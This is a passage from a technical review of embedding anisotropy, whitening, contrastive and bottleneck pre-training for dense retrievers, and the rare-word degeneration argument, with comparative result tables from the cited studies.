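| RepBERT | Robust04 | Robust04 | 0.344 | 0.347 | 0.354 |
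| RepBERT | ClueWeb09b | ClueWeb09b | 0.193 | 0.219 | 0.228 |
| RepBERT | MS-MARCO | Robust04 | 0.216 | 0.300 | 0.301 |

The gains were often largest when the test collection differed from the training collection. On Robust04, a ColBERT trained on MS-MARCO and corrected with Glow outperformed an uncorrected ColBERT trained on Robust04. For RepBERT, correcting each token vector before summing worked better on Robust04 and ClueWeb09b, where whitening reached 0.373 and 0.237. Jung and colleagues suggest that this is because these collections have short keyword queries.

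In their experiments, they re-ranked a set of candidate documents rather than searching a whole collection. They also simplified both systems, dropping ColBERT's final projection and using cosine similarity in RepBERT where the original uses dot products. Gains over these weakened versions may not carry over to the originals. A later retrieval study, *Hierarchical Semantic Retrieval with Cobweb* (2025), also found that whitening helps ordinary dot-product search when the vectors are anisotropic.

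### Whether the cone caused the failure

Isotropy and scores rose together in these results, which suggests but does not prove that anisotropy caused the poor scores. Whitening makes vectors isotropic whether or not anisotropy was the problem. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) whitened the vectors of seven models that started with very different average cosines, and all seven averages ended between 0.001 and 0.040. Whitening also suppresses directions that encode word frequency and gives weak directions more influence, so any of these changes could explain the higher scores.

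The results for ColBERT do not fit the view that anisotropy is the cause, because larger increases in isotropy did not consistently bring larger gains. On MS-MARCO, whitening reduced the average cosine from 0.223 to 0.009 and raised nDCG@10 by 6.8%. NICE, another flow, reduced the average cosine only to 0.191 but still raised nDCG@10 by 5.4%. When Jung and colleagues trained on MS-MARCO and tested on Robust04, both methods gained about 20%, although the average cosine was 0.022 after whitening and 0.138 after NICE.

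A side result in *Sentence-BERT* is evidence against the shared offset as the main cause of BERT's poor scores. Reimers and Gurevych repeated their comparison with Euclidean distance in place of cosine similarity, and the results stayed roughly the same. A shared offset does not affect Euclidean distances, so if it had been the main problem, BERT's scores should have improved greatly. The unequal spread of the vectors around their mean could still be the cause, because a few directions with high variance dominate Euclidean distance too.

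Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2022) tested the explanation in *PromptBERT* by comparing averages of the last-layer vectors with averages of the static embeddings. The table gives the average STS score over seven collections, with the average cosine similarity between random sentences in parentheses.

| Model | Static embeddings | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, uncased | 56.0 (0.83) | 52.6 (0.49) |
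| BERT-base, cased | 56.7 (0.58) | 56.9 (0.75) |
| RoBERTa-base | 55.9 (0.57) | 53.5 (0.96) |

In uncased BERT, the last layer is much more isotropic than the static embeddings but scores lower. In cased BERT, the last layer is less isotropic and scores about the same. Only RoBERTa fits the usual explanation that low isotropy causes low scores, because its last layer is both less isotropic and lower-scoring than its static embeddings.

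Isotropy does not suit every task either. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) cites Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), whose work suggests that higher anisotropy might help with clustering texts by meaning, and Ding and colleagues (2022), who found that reducing anisotropy did not consistently help on common language-understanding tasks. Rajaee and Pilehvar's fine-tuned BERT also performed worse when they centered each cluster of its vectors.

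Some evidence still supports the corrections. Rajaee and Pilehvar found that making multilingual BERT's vectors more isotropic improved its performance on sentence similarity tasks and reduced the influence of word frequency. Because these changes occurred together, the reduced influence of frequency could explain the better performance.

### Bias in the static embeddings

Jiang and colleagues attribute the failure to the static embeddings, whose positions reflect properties unrelated to meaning. In two-dimensional plots of the embedding tables, frequent tokens cluster together, word beginnings separate from word fragments, and, in cased models, capitalized tokens form their own region.

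These biases can exist without a cone. The average cosine between two of RoBERTa's static embeddings is only 0.02, but averages of these embeddings over random sentences have a cosine of 0.57. Averaging causes part of the increase because it cancels the parts that differ between tokens and keeps the parts they share. If tokens had a cosine of 0.0235 and were otherwise unrelated, averages over 20 tokens would have a cosine of about 0.33. Sentences also share many tokens, such as "the" and the period, which raises the cosine further.

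To measure the harm, Jiang and colleagues deleted word fragments, capitalized tokens, punctuation and the 36 most frequent tokens before averaging the static embeddings. Scores rose to 63.1 for uncased BERT, 66.1 for cased BERT and 67.6 for RoBERTa, all higher than GloVe's score. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) describes a gentler method by Arora and colleagues, which weights each word by $a/(a+p)$, where $p$ is the word's frequency and $a$ is a constant. With $a=0.001$, a word that makes up 5% of all text gets a weight of 0.02, and one that makes up 0.001% gets 0.99.

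The deleted tokens include "dog", "woman" and "playing", which are unlikely to be among the 36 most frequent tokens of English. The list probably comes from the similarity benchmarks, in which case part of the gain would be specific to them. Jiang and colleagues also did not measure the average cosine after the deletions. Deleting tokens that many sentences share should lower that average, so the experiment does not fully separate bias from anisotropy.

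Fuster Baggetto and Fresno argue in *Is Anisotropy Really the Cause of BERT Embeddings Not Being Semantic?* (2022) that tokens biased by frequency, word splitting, punctuation and capitalization cause both the anisotropy of BERT's embeddings and their poor match with meaning. But removing these tokens did not fully fix either problem, so there must be other causes.

Jiang and colleagues trace the bias to weight tying. They briefly pre-trained one pair of BERT-like models that differed only in whether their weights were tied. Averaged static embeddings scored 49.4 in the untied model and 45.7 in the tied one, while the untied model's output weights scored 43.3. This limited evidence suggests that word prediction biases the output weights, and that tying carries the bias into the input embeddings.

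Twelve layers of processing left the STS score unchanged or slightly worse in all three models. This is consistent with the claim that contextual vectors are nearly a linear map of static ones but does not establish it, because two sets of vectors can get similar scores for different reasons. Jiang and colleagues also found that BERT's layers do compute useful information about a sentence. They placed each sentence in a template such as *This sentence: "..." means [MASK]* and used the last-layer vector of the mask symbol as the sentence vector. Without any fine-tuning, uncased BERT scored 67.9 with this method, compared with 52.6 for the average of its last-layer vectors.

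The mask symbol gets all its information about the sentence through attention, so the result shows that BERT's processing is useful at masked positions, but it is weaker evidence that the processing is useful for real tokens. Scores also depended heavily on the template, ranging from 39.3 to 73.4 on the STS benchmark's development set.

Whitening can be used as a simple test of the strong claim for sentence vectors. If every last-layer vector were $e_xA+b$, a sentence average would be the same map applied to the average static embedding. Whitening cancels any invertible linear map, apart from a rotation that leaves cosines unchanged. Whitened averages of the last layer and of the static embeddings would then get identical STS scores, so a clear difference would refute the claim. Equal scores would not prove it, because the scores would also be nearly equal under the weaker relation, in which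 neighboring words contribute through fixed matrices.

### Corrections for newer embedding models

Developers now train most embedding models with contrastive methods such as SimCSE, so their vectors need less correction afterward. But *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) found that these models still have a large mean vector that barely changes with language or prompt. The widely used e5-large-instruct produces vectors of length 1 whose mean has length 0.85, so the average cosine between random texts is about 0.72.

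Ren and colleagues compared two ways of removing this mean. One subtracts it, and the other removes only each vector's component along its direction $\hat\mu$:

$$e'=\frac{e-(e\cdot\hat\mu)\hat\mu}{\lVert e-(e\cdot\hat\mu)\hat\mu\rVert}$$

Removing the mean vector's direction from each embedding should be less sensitive to estimation errors than subtracting the mean, because an error in the mean's length has no effect. Ren and colleagues tested both methods on 38 models, with over 600 tasks per model. On classification, removing the direction improved 29 models by more than twice the standard error of the gain, and no model had a comparable loss. Retrieval also improved on average, but five models from one family contributed about four fifths of the total effect. The researchers had deliberately included models with large means, so the number of models that improved probably overstates the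 benefit for a typical model.

They then compared more aggressive corrections on five models. The table gives the change in the average score, in percentage points.

| Model | Length of the mean | Mean direction removed | Top centered direction removed | Full whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.62 | +0.56 | −5.18 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | +0.69 | +0.87 | −0.64 |
| bge-base-v1.5 | 0.59 | +0.23 | +0.26 | −1.79 |
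| nomic-v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.70 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.64 |

Whitening made every model perform worse, especially the one with the longest mean vector. Ren and colleagues fitted the whitening on Wikipedia sentences. Su and colleagues got better results by fitting it on the target texts, so fitting it separately for each task might do less harm. Still, the result contradicts the idea that more isotropy is always better.

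The small gains are also hard to attribute to removing the offset. Subtracting the mean without rescaling the vectors to length 1 changed scores by at most 0.15 points. This is expected for classification, since a classifier with its own constant term can absorb an offset. After subtraction, e5-large-instruct's vectors have a typical length of only about 0.53, so rescaling nearly doubles their length. If the classifier penalizes large weights, the larger inputs could explain part of the gain.

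Current models can also perform well without high isotropy. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, measured IsoScore on 10,000 Wikipedia texts. Averaged vectors from BERT-large scored 0.097, while the 7.6-billion-parameter gte-Qwen2 scored 0.078 with search-query prompts and 0.005 with classification prompts. Using 2 of its 3,584 dimensions, gte-Qwen2 classified texts slightly better than E5-large, a smaller embedding model, did with all 1,024. Classification may need only a few directions that separate the categories, whereas retrieval and sentence similarity lost more accuracy with fewer dimensions.

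Some of the anisotropy in newer systems comes from giving the model input in the wrong format. *Fusion Embedding* (2026) describes a system that trains an audio encoder to match the vectors of a frozen text model. When the text model received bare captions, its vectors had an average cosine of 0.946, and standardizing them raised the share of searches with the right result in the top ten from 0.475 to 0.590. Putting the captions in the format the text model expects lowered the average cosine to between 0.61 and 0.64 and raised the share to 0.593 without standardization. Standardization then added only 3.3 points.

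## Training encoders for retrieval

Whitening and similar corrections only rearrange the information in a vector. If an encoder did not learn during pre-training to condense a passage into one vector, these corrections cannot add the missing summary. Search depends on such summaries, so researchers have designed methods that train encoders to produce them.

### One vector for a whole passage

A dense retriever encodes each document in advance and stores it as one vector. It then encodes each incoming query and ranks the documents by the dot product or cosine similarity between the query and document vectors. BERT's last layer outputs 768 numbers per token, or 76,800 for a 100-token passage, but the retriever keeps only 768 for the whole passage. Because it computes these before the query arrives, they have to serve every question someone might ask about the passage. A cross-encoder avoids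 this problem by processing the query and passage together, but it has to run once for every query-passage pair.

BERT works well as a cross-encoder even with little training data, but needs a lot of data and elaborate methods to become a good dense retriever. In *Condenser*, Gao and Callan (2021) attribute this to BERT's attention patterns rather than a lack of language knowledge, since both systems start from the same network. In most middle layers, the classification token attends to the text much as ordinary tokens do, and the other tokens do not attend to it. It attends broadly to the sequence only in the last layer, for the next-sentence task. Gao and Callan say that BERT lacks "structural readiness", so fine-tuning uses many of its updates to rearrange attention. Averaging the token vectors does not solve the problem either, because masked-word training never compares such averages.

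The weakness is most visible on unfamiliar material. BEIR is a benchmark of 18 search collections from many fields, most without training data. *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (Izacard, Caron and colleagues, 2021) compared retrievers on 14 of them by nDCG@10, here multiplied by 100. DPR, an early retriever that fine-tunes BERT on questions and matching passages, averaged 25.5. BM25, a 1990s formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight, averaged 43.0.

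### Contrastive training

Contrastive training gives the encoder a small search task at every step. For a query $q$, a matching document $d_1$ and other documents $d_2,\dots,d_N$, the loss, which has the same form as TACO's, is

$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,d_1)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s(q,d_j)/\tau}}$$

where $s$ is the dot product or cosine, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to small differences in score. Researchers call this loss InfoNCE. The wrong answers, or negatives, often come from the same training batch, so a batch of 64 pairs gives every query 63 negatives without any extra encoding.

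Suppose all vectors have length 1, the matching document has a cosine of 0.8 with the query, two other documents have cosines of 0.2 and 0, and $\tau$ is 0.1. The matching document's share of the total is $e^8/(e^8+e^2+1)$, or 0.997, and the loss is 0.003. Adding the same vector of length 3, perpendicular to all four, to each of them changes the cosines to 0.98, 0.92 and 0.90. The ranking is the same, but the matching document's share falls to 0.50 and the loss rises to 0.69. InfoNCE therefore penalizes a narrow cone even when the cone doesn't change the ranking.

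With many negatives, the loss splits into two parts. The sum in the denominator is then close to $N$ times the average of $e^{s/\tau}$ over random pairs. Apart from the constant $\log N$, the expected loss is

$$-\frac1\tau E\big[x\cdot x^+\big]+E_x\Big[\log E_y\, e^{x\cdot y/\tau}\Big]$$

where $x$ and $x^+$ are the vectors of a matching pair and $y$ is the vector of a random text. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, identified the two properties that these terms reward. The first term rewards alignment, which means that matching texts have nearby vectors. The second rewards uniformity, the even spread that Boukhari measured in the hybrid encoder.

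*SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) connects the uniformity term to singular values. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the term cannot be smaller than the average dot product over all pairs, divided by $\tau$. If all dot products are positive, their sum is an upper limit on the largest squared singular value. The squared singular values of a matrix of unit vectors add up to the number of vectors, so lowering the largest one should flatten the spectrum.

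The argument covers only the vectors' shared offset, because the average dot product equals the squared length of the mean vector, and it does not apply once the mean is zero. Even then, the exponential in the loss favors spreading the vectors further. With $\tau=1$, vectors split evenly between (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have a mean of zero and a uniformity term of 0.43. Spreading them evenly over (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) keeps the mean at zero and lowers the term to 0.24.

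SimCSE needs no labeled pairs. It encodes every sentence twice and treats the two vectors as a match. The vectors differ because dropout, a standard training technique, sets a random 10% of the network's intermediate values to zero. Gao, Yao and Chen trained BERT this way on a million Wikipedia sentences. They also trained a version on labeled inference data, where the match is a sentence that the first one implies and a contradicting sentence is an especially hard negative. The table shows rank correlations with human similarity ratings, averaged over the seven collections that the whitening and flow experiments also used.

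| Sentence vectors | Average score |
|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 61.3 |
| BERT, first and last layers averaged | 56.7 |
| The same, whitened | 66.3 |
| SimCSE without labels | 76.3 |
| SimCSE with labeled inference pairs | 81.6 |

The BERT baseline is 7 points lower than the one Su and colleagues reported for the same two layers. This may be partly because papers combine the collections in different ways, an inconsistency that Gao, Yao and Chen themselves criticize.

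Their dropout tests show that uniformity without alignment is not enough to produce good sentence vectors. On the development set of the STS benchmark, SimCSE scored 82.5. It scored 71.1 without dropout and 43.6 with the same dropout pattern for both copies of a sentence. In both of these versions, the two vectors of a pair were identical. The vectors spread out in all three versions, but sentences with similar meanings drifted far apart in the two with identical pairs. Whitening and the flow also improved uniformity but worsened alignment.

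SimCSE's progress on sentence similarity did not carry over to search. In tests by Izacard and colleagues, a SimCSE model based on RoBERTa-large was among the unsupervised retrievers that generally did worse than BM25. Their own model, Contriever, starts from BERT and learns to match two random spans of the same document, with 10% of the tokens deleted from each. The spans can overlap, so the training rewards exact word matches, much as BM25 does. Contriever takes its negatives from a queue of vectors from earlier batches. The weights that produce these vectors change slowly, so old vectors remain comparable with new ones. More negatives generally gave better results.

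Cropping worked badly for SimCSE, where removing 10% of each sentence lowered the development score from 82.5 to 77.8. Cropping probably works better on documents because two spans of a document usually share a topic, while shortening a sentence can change its meaning.

Trained without labeled data, Contriever found more of the relevant documents in its first 100 results than BM25 did on 11 of 15 BEIR collections, though BM25 still ordered the top ten better on average. After fine-tuning on MS-MARCO web searches, Contriever averaged 46.6 on nDCG@10, ahead of BM25's 43.0. The benefit of contrastive pre-training was clearest when the researchers fine-tuned on a few thousand queries from the target collection.

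| Collection | Training queries | BM25 | BERT | BERT, first fine-tuned on MS-MARCO | Contriever | Contriever, first fine-tuned on MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 729 | 66.5 | 75.2 | 80.9 | 84.0 | 84.8 |
| NFCorpus | 2,590 | 32.5 | 29.9 | 33.2 | 33.6 | 35.8 |
| FiQA | 5,500 | 23.6 | 26.1 | 30.9 | 36.4 | 38.1 |

On all three collections, Contriever without MS-MARCO beat BERT with it, although MS-MARCO has about half a million labeled queries.

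### Forcing text through one vector

Gao and Callan kept masked-word prediction but changed the network so that the prediction depends on a single vector. They divided BERT's twelve layers into six early and six late ones and added a two-layer head that predicts the hidden words. The head receives the token vectors from the early layers and the classification symbol's vector from the last layer. Information that the late layers compute about the text can therefore reach the head only through the classification symbol, and the loss trains that symbol to collect it. Gao and Callan also kept the ordinary masked-word loss on the last layer to protect the pre-trained weights from the untrained head.

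They trained this model, Condenser, on BERT's original texts for about a week on four consumer graphics cards and then discarded the head. The table compares Condenser and BERT after fine-tuning. Natural Questions consists of questions from Google searches, and its score is the share of questions with an answer in the top 20 passages.

| Task | Training examples | BERT | Condenser |
|---|---|---|---|
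| Sentence similarity (STS benchmark) | 500 | 68.6 | 76.6 |
| Sentence similarity (STS benchmark) | all, about 6,000 | 82.5 | 85.6 |
| Natural Questions, top 20 | 1,000 | 66.6 | 72.7 |
| Natural Questions, top 20 | all, about 60,000 | 78.4 | 80.1 |
| Same Wikipedia section or not | 1,000 | 72 | 73 |
| Same Wikipedia section or not | all, about 1.8 million | 80 | 80 |

Condenser's advantage was largest when there was little training data, as expected from the readiness argument. The Wikipedia task also fits the argument, because deciding whether two sentences come from the same section closely resembles BERT's next-sentence task, so BERT's classification symbol already had suitable training. Contrastive pre-training scored about the same as Condenser on Natural Questions (72.9 with 1,000 training examples and 80.9 with all of them), but it used batches of 4,096 pairs.

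*RetroMAE* (2022) tightens the bottleneck by giving the decoder one vector for the whole text, whereas MAE-LM gives it a vector for every visible token. The decoder also receives a heavily masked copy of the text, while the encoder reads a moderately masked one. Because the decoder has only one layer, it can rebuild the text only if the sentence vector carries much of the content. RetroMAE also uses a variant called enhanced decoding, in which the decoder predicts every token and no position can attend to itself.

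*SimLM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) combines a similar bottleneck with ELECTRA's idea of replacing words in the input. This makes the pre-training input more like the ordinary text that a retriever processes later. SimLM outperformed ColBERTv2, which needs far more space because it stores many vectors per passage.

### Predicting a bag of words

*Drop your Decoder* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2024) investigates why these decoders help by comparing BERT with four encoders trained further from BERT's weights. One used masked-word prediction alone, and the other three each added a decoder. The three types were auto-encoding, which fills in a heavily masked copy of the text, autoregressive, which predicts the text from left to right, and enhanced decoding.

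Each encoder's masked-word loss was measured on 10,000 passages from MS-MARCO and 10,000 from Wikipedia before the encoder was fine-tuned for search. The MS-MARCO metric is MRR@10, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or 0 if none is in the top ten. Scores are multiplied by 100. Natural Questions and TriviaQA are scored on answers in the top 20.

| Training after BERT | Loss, MS-MARCO | MRR@10, MS-MARCO | Loss, Wikipedia | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
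|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.94 | 36.1 | 2.95 | 83.1 | 82.2 |
| Masked words only | 1.89 | 37.3 | 1.77 | 84.0 | 83.8 |
| With auto-encoding decoder | 1.95 | 37.7 | 1.83 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| With autoregressive decoder | 1.98 | 37.1 | 1.86 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| With enhanced decoding | 2.00 | 38.1 | 1.89 | 84.5 | 84.5 |

All four further-trained encoders had a much lower masked-word loss than BERT and retrieved better. Among the four, the one with the lowest loss was not the best retriever, so Ma and colleagues conclude that a lower loss does not always mean better retrieval. However, the four encoders' retrieval scores differ by about one point at most.

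Ma and colleagues then removed the decoder. Their method multiplies the classification symbol's last-layer vector by the static embedding table to score every vocabulary word, and trains the vector to give high scores to all the words in the passage at once, regardless of order. This bag-of-words loss, added to the masked-word loss, pushes the vector towards a list of the input words. In the near-linear account, a close dependence on input words is a defect, but here it improved search.

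| Method | MS-MARCO, MRR@10 | Natural Questions, top 20 | TriviaQA, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 18.7 | 59.1 | 66.9 |
| DPR | 31.7 | 74.4 | 79.3 |
| Condenser | 36.6 | 83.2 | 81.9 |
| SimLM | 39.1 | 84.3 | 83.8 |
| RetroMAE | 39.3 | 84.4 | 84.5 |
| Bag-of-words prediction | 40.1 | 84.6 | 84.9 |

These systems were fine-tuned differently, which greatly affects their scores. DPR, a fine-tuned BERT, scored 31.7 on MS-MARCO, but plain BERT fine-tuned with Ma and colleagues' procedure scored 36.1, almost as high as Condenser.

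A comparison in which the models had identical fine-tuning is more informative. Further masked-word training on MS-MARCO's own passages raised BERT's score from 36.1 to 39.2, and adding the bag-of-words loss raised it to 40.1. On the 18 BEIR collections, the average nDCG@10 was 37.9 for BERT, 42.4 after more masked-word training and 44.3 with the bag-of-words loss added. Masked-word training alone therefore provided about three quarters of the gain on MS-MARCO and 70% on BEIR. If this training steadily made vectors worse for search, more of it should not have helped so much. Familiarity with the MS-MARCO text may explain part of the gain there.

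The bag-of-words loss did not help everywhere, and on ArguAna, a collection of arguments and counterarguments, it lowered the score from 49.6 to 41.9. Masking 30% or 45% of the encoder's input instead of 15% also did not improve results on BEIR. The method's main practical advantage is speed. It processed 266 passages per second in pre-training, compared with 270 for masked words alone and 86 for enhanced decoding, whose original code spends much of its time preparing masks.

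### Reading retrieval vectors as words

DPR's query and passage vectors have the same length as the vectors from which BERT predicts hidden words. In *What Are You Token About?*, Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022) fed DPR's vectors into BERT's original output stage to see which words would score highly. The top words were easy to interpret, even though DPR's contrastive training never uses this output stage. For the question "How many judges currently serve on the Supreme Court?", they included "justices" and the answer, "nine".

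Words that a question shares with its correct passage scored especially high. Of these words, 63% appeared in the top 20 for the question and 53% in the top 20 for the passage, up from 16% and 8% in BERT before DPR's training. In passage vectors, the shared words also ranked higher than passage words in general, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.26 compared with 0.03.

Contrastive training thus moved DPR's vectors closer to particular words. This differs from the near-linear collapse of token vectors, because DPR's vectors weight some input words more than others and include words that are not in the input. Almost 14% of the top five words for questions appeared in the passage but not in the question. The projection does not show how much of this depends on context, because a fixed function of the input words could also produce synonyms and give rare words more weight.

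Ram and colleagues found that DPR often fails when a text's vector loses an important word, a problem they call "token amnesia". For "Where was Michael Jack born?", the word "michael" ranked low in the correct passage's vector, and DPR missed the passage. To restore word information, they searched for a vector for each vocabulary word that would make BERT's output stage predict that word, and then whitened these vectors. They added a weighted average of the vectors for a text's words to the text's original vector, giving rare words more weight.

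This raised DPR's average on BEIR from 21.4 to 26.4, but raised that of S-MPNet, a much stronger retriever, only from 43.1 to 44.1. On simple questions about named people and places, S-MPNet improved from 57.6 to 68.5, below BM25's 71.4. Single-vector retrievers still had trouble with exact names after the repair.

Ma and colleagues used the same kind of projection on encoders before fine-tuning. For a passage about jail inmates' bank accounts, BERT's top words included "people", "them" and "person", while the encoder with bag-of-words training had "account", "atm" and "jail". They attribute the better retrieval to this wider coverage of the input words. But the auto-encoding decoder and further masked-word training also improved retrieval over BERT without increasing coverage, so coverage can explain only part of the gains.

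BERT's token vectors already hold much of the word information that its classification symbol lacks. Lin, Li and Lin (2022), in *Aggretriever*, extract it without any further pre-training:

1. BERT's output stage turns each token's last-layer vector into probabilities for all 30,522 vocabulary entries.
2. A learned layer computes an importance weight for each token from the same vector and multiplies the token's probabilities by it.
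3. For each vocabulary entry, the system keeps the highest value that any token gives it.
4. It divides the vocabulary at random into 640 groups of about 48 entries and keeps the largest value in each group, with a minus sign for half of the entries in the group. The signs reduce false matches between different words that share a group.
5. It appends a 128-number version of the classification symbol's vector, which brings the total back to 768.

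The researchers then fine-tuned the system on MS-MARCO. The table compares the system with retrievers that use only the [CLS] token. All scores are multiplied by 100.

| Retriever | MS-MARCO, MRR@10 | The same, 1,000 training queries | BEIR, nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (no training) | 18.8 | 18.8 | 43.0 |
| BERT, classification symbol | 31.4 | 15.3 | 38.2 |
| Condenser, classification symbol | 33.5 | 19.1 | 39.3 |
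| BERT, Aggretriever | 34.3 | 20.7 | 44.9 |

Aggretriever outperformed Condenser, which had a week of extra pre-training, and the gap was widest on the unfamiliar BEIR collections. However, an improved Condenser that adds contrastive pre-training did better when trained on 1,000 queries, scoring 23.4 with its [CLS] token alone.

In an ablation on DistilBERT, the full method scored 34.1 on MS-MARCO. When Lin and colleagues skipped the output stage and let each token count only for its own vocabulary entry, the score fell only to 33.2. When they kept the output stage but weighted all tokens equally, it fell to 30.8, no better than the classification symbol alone. Most of the benefit came from knowing which words occur and how important each one is. Contextual processing contributes through the importance weights, which the system computes from contextual vectors.

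### Encoders and large decoders

Decoders with billions of parameters now produce the highest-scoring text vectors. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested BM25, two encoders and six decoder-based retrievers. They used 13 BEIR collections and BRIGHT, whose queries require reasoning, such as finding the theorem that solves a problem. The table gives the average nDCG@10, multiplied by 100.

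| Retriever | Type | Parameters | Released | BEIR | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Word matching | | | 42.0 | 14.5 |
| Contriever | Encoder | 110 million | January 2022 | 47.3 | 15.0 |
| BGE-M3 | Encoder | 561 million | January 2024 | 50.3 | 12.2 |
| Linq | Decoder | 7 billion | May 2024 | 62.2 | 24.2 |
| GTE | Decoder | 7 billion | June 2024 | 62.8 | 23.3 |
| ReasonIR | Decoder | 8 billion | April 2025 | 52.7 | 24.3 |
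| Qwen3 | Decoder | 8 billion | July 2025 | 64.9 | 22.7 |
| DIVER | Decoder | 4 billion | August 2025 | 53.5 | 29.0 |
| ReasonEmbed | Decoder | 8 billion | October 2025 | 48.3 | 37.9 |

The decoders in the table are between 7 and 73 times as large as the encoders, and most are newer, so the table does not show that predicting the next word prepares a model for search better than predicting masked words. The Ettin project found that encoders were better at retrieval than decoders of the same size trained on the same data. GTE also blurs the distinction between encoders and decoders, because its designers changed the underlying decoder so that attention runs in both directions, as in an encoder.

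Li and colleagues then changed the queries in five ways and measured how much each retriever's score dropped. Spelling errors on MS-MARCO lowered Contriever's score by about 42% and BGE-M3's by about 17%, compared with 6 to 12% for Linq, GTE and Qwen3. DIVER and ReasonEmbed, two decoders trained for reasoning, lost about 27%. Replacing words with synonyms caused large losses in every model. Reordering words affected Contriever the least, lowering its score by only about 3% on Natural Questions. This would be expected if its averaged vectors were not very sensitive to word order, but the study did not test that explanation.

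They also simulated an attacker who adds 50 artificial documents to a collection, optimized with full access to the retriever. On Natural Questions, at least one of these documents reached the top 20 for 95% of test queries with Contriever, 21% with BGE-M3, 5% with Qwen3 and none with GTE. Contriever's result partly reflects its scoring rule, because it uses dot products and the attacker can raise a document's score by making its vector longer.

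The average cosine between random documents predicted some of these weaknesses. Across seven dense retrievers, excluding Contriever, models with a higher average cosine lost more from spelling errors, with correlations of 0.92 on Natural Questions and 0.91 on MS-MARCO. For synonyms, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.97. IsoScore showed no consistent relationship with these losses. Seven models are a small sample, and at least two of them share the Qwen3 backbone. GTE was the most stable model overall, but Tsukagoshi and Sasano had measured low IsoScores for a GTE model of this type, which fits poorly with the idea that stable retrieval needs isotropic vectors.

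To test whether crowding causes the instability, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on MS-MARCO and added a penalty for high cosines between documents. On the financial questions of FiQA, the average cosine fell from 0.80 to 0.14, but the retrieval score stayed at 35.5 and stability did not consistently improve. *COCO-LM* similarly reports that removing the cone barely changed accuracy in language understanding. Li and colleagues recommend using the average cosine as a warning sign, but not as a training target.

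They also gave the same small model attention in both directions, hoping to reproduce GTE's stability, but found no consistent benefit. They suspect that such a conversion needs much more pre-training than a pass over MS-MARCO. One possible route is to use text-diffusion models, which usually have attention in both directions and learn to restore texts in which anywhere from a few to all of the tokens are masked. Retrievers built on them would bring back a form of masked-word training at the scale of large decoders, but Li and colleagues' comparison includes none.

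## Rare words and text generation

Research on text generation has looked for degeneration in the static embedding table, while research on retrieval mostly studies the vectors of whole texts. In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) trained a translation model and found that almost any two of its word embeddings had a positive cosine similarity, whereas word2vec's embeddings spread out around the origin. They traced the difference to the way the prediction loss treats rare words.

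### The push on a word that never occurs

Suppose the vocabulary contains a word that never appears in the training text. Let $e$ be its embedding and $h_i$ the vector from which the model predicts the token $x_i$. If everything except $e$ is fixed, the loss at position $i$ is

$$L_i(e) = -h_i\cdot e_{x_i}+\log\big(\exp(h_i\cdot e)+C_i\big)$$

where $C_i$ is the sum of the exponentiated scores of all other words. Only the second term depends on $e$. It always exceeds $\log C_i$ and approaches that value as $h_i\cdot e$ goes to minus infinity. The loss is therefore lowest when $e$ has a very negative dot product with every hidden state at once. Gao and colleagues call $v$ a uniformly negative direction if $v\cdot h_i<0$ for all $i$. If such a direction exists, the loss keeps falling as $e$ moves out along it, and the best embedding is infinitely long.

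The gradient of $L_i$ with respect to $e$ is $p_ih_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the absent word at position $i$. Gradient descent therefore pushes $e$ away from the hidden state at every position, and the push is stronger where $p_i$ is larger.

A small example shows how this brings unrelated words together. The two hidden states are (2, 1) and (2, −1), and $C_i$ is 4 at both. Two absent words start with opposite embeddings, (0, 1) and (0, −1). The table shows how each embedding changes separately under gradient descent with a step size of 1.

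| Step | First word | Second word | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | −1 |
| 1 | (−0.49, 0.84) | (−0.49, −0.84) | −0.49 |
| 2 | (−0.71, 0.77) | (−0.71, −0.77) | −0.09 |
| 3 | (−0.85, 0.73) | (−0.85, −0.73) | 0.16 |

The embeddings of both words move left, away from the hidden states, and in the limit they point in the same direction, regardless of what the words mean.

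The result depends on where the hidden states lie. If a third hidden state is added at (−1, 0), no direction has a negative dot product with all three, and the best embedding is at about (−0.56, 0) instead of at infinity. In general, a uniformly negative direction $v$ exists exactly when no weighted average of the hidden states with nonnegative weights equals zero. If such an average equaled zero, its dot product with $v$ would be zero, but that dot product would also be a weighted average of negative numbers and therefore negative.

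Gao and colleagues argue that layer normalization almost guarantees this condition. It produces $h=g\odot z+b$, where $g$ holds the learned gains, $b$ the learned biases, and the coordinates of $z$ add up to zero. Take the vector $u=(1/g_1,\dots,1/g_d)$. Its dot product with every hidden state is

$$u\cdot h=\sum_j z_j+\sum_j\frac{b_j}{g_j}=\sum_j\frac{b_j}{g_j}$$

The vector $u$ has the same dot product with every normalized vector. Unless that dot product is zero, either $u$ or $-u$ is uniformly negative, meaning that its dot product with all of these vectors is negative. BERT normalizes its vectors just before scoring words, so the argument also applies to masked-word training.

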